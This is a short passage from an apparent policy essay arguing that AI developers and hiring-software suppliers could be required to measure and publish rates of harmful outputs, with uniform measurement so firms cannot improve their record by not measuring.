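The objections about volume and incentives apply strongly to a duty to report every case, but less to a duty to measure and publish rates. A supplier of hiring software could send a regulator the kind of small table that insurers compile for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, and a chatbot developer could publish the rate of each agreed category of harmful reply. If every developer had to make the same measurements, a company could not improve its record by choosing not to measure. To study effects on prices, a regulator would have to collect the data itself, since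 no single seller has enough.
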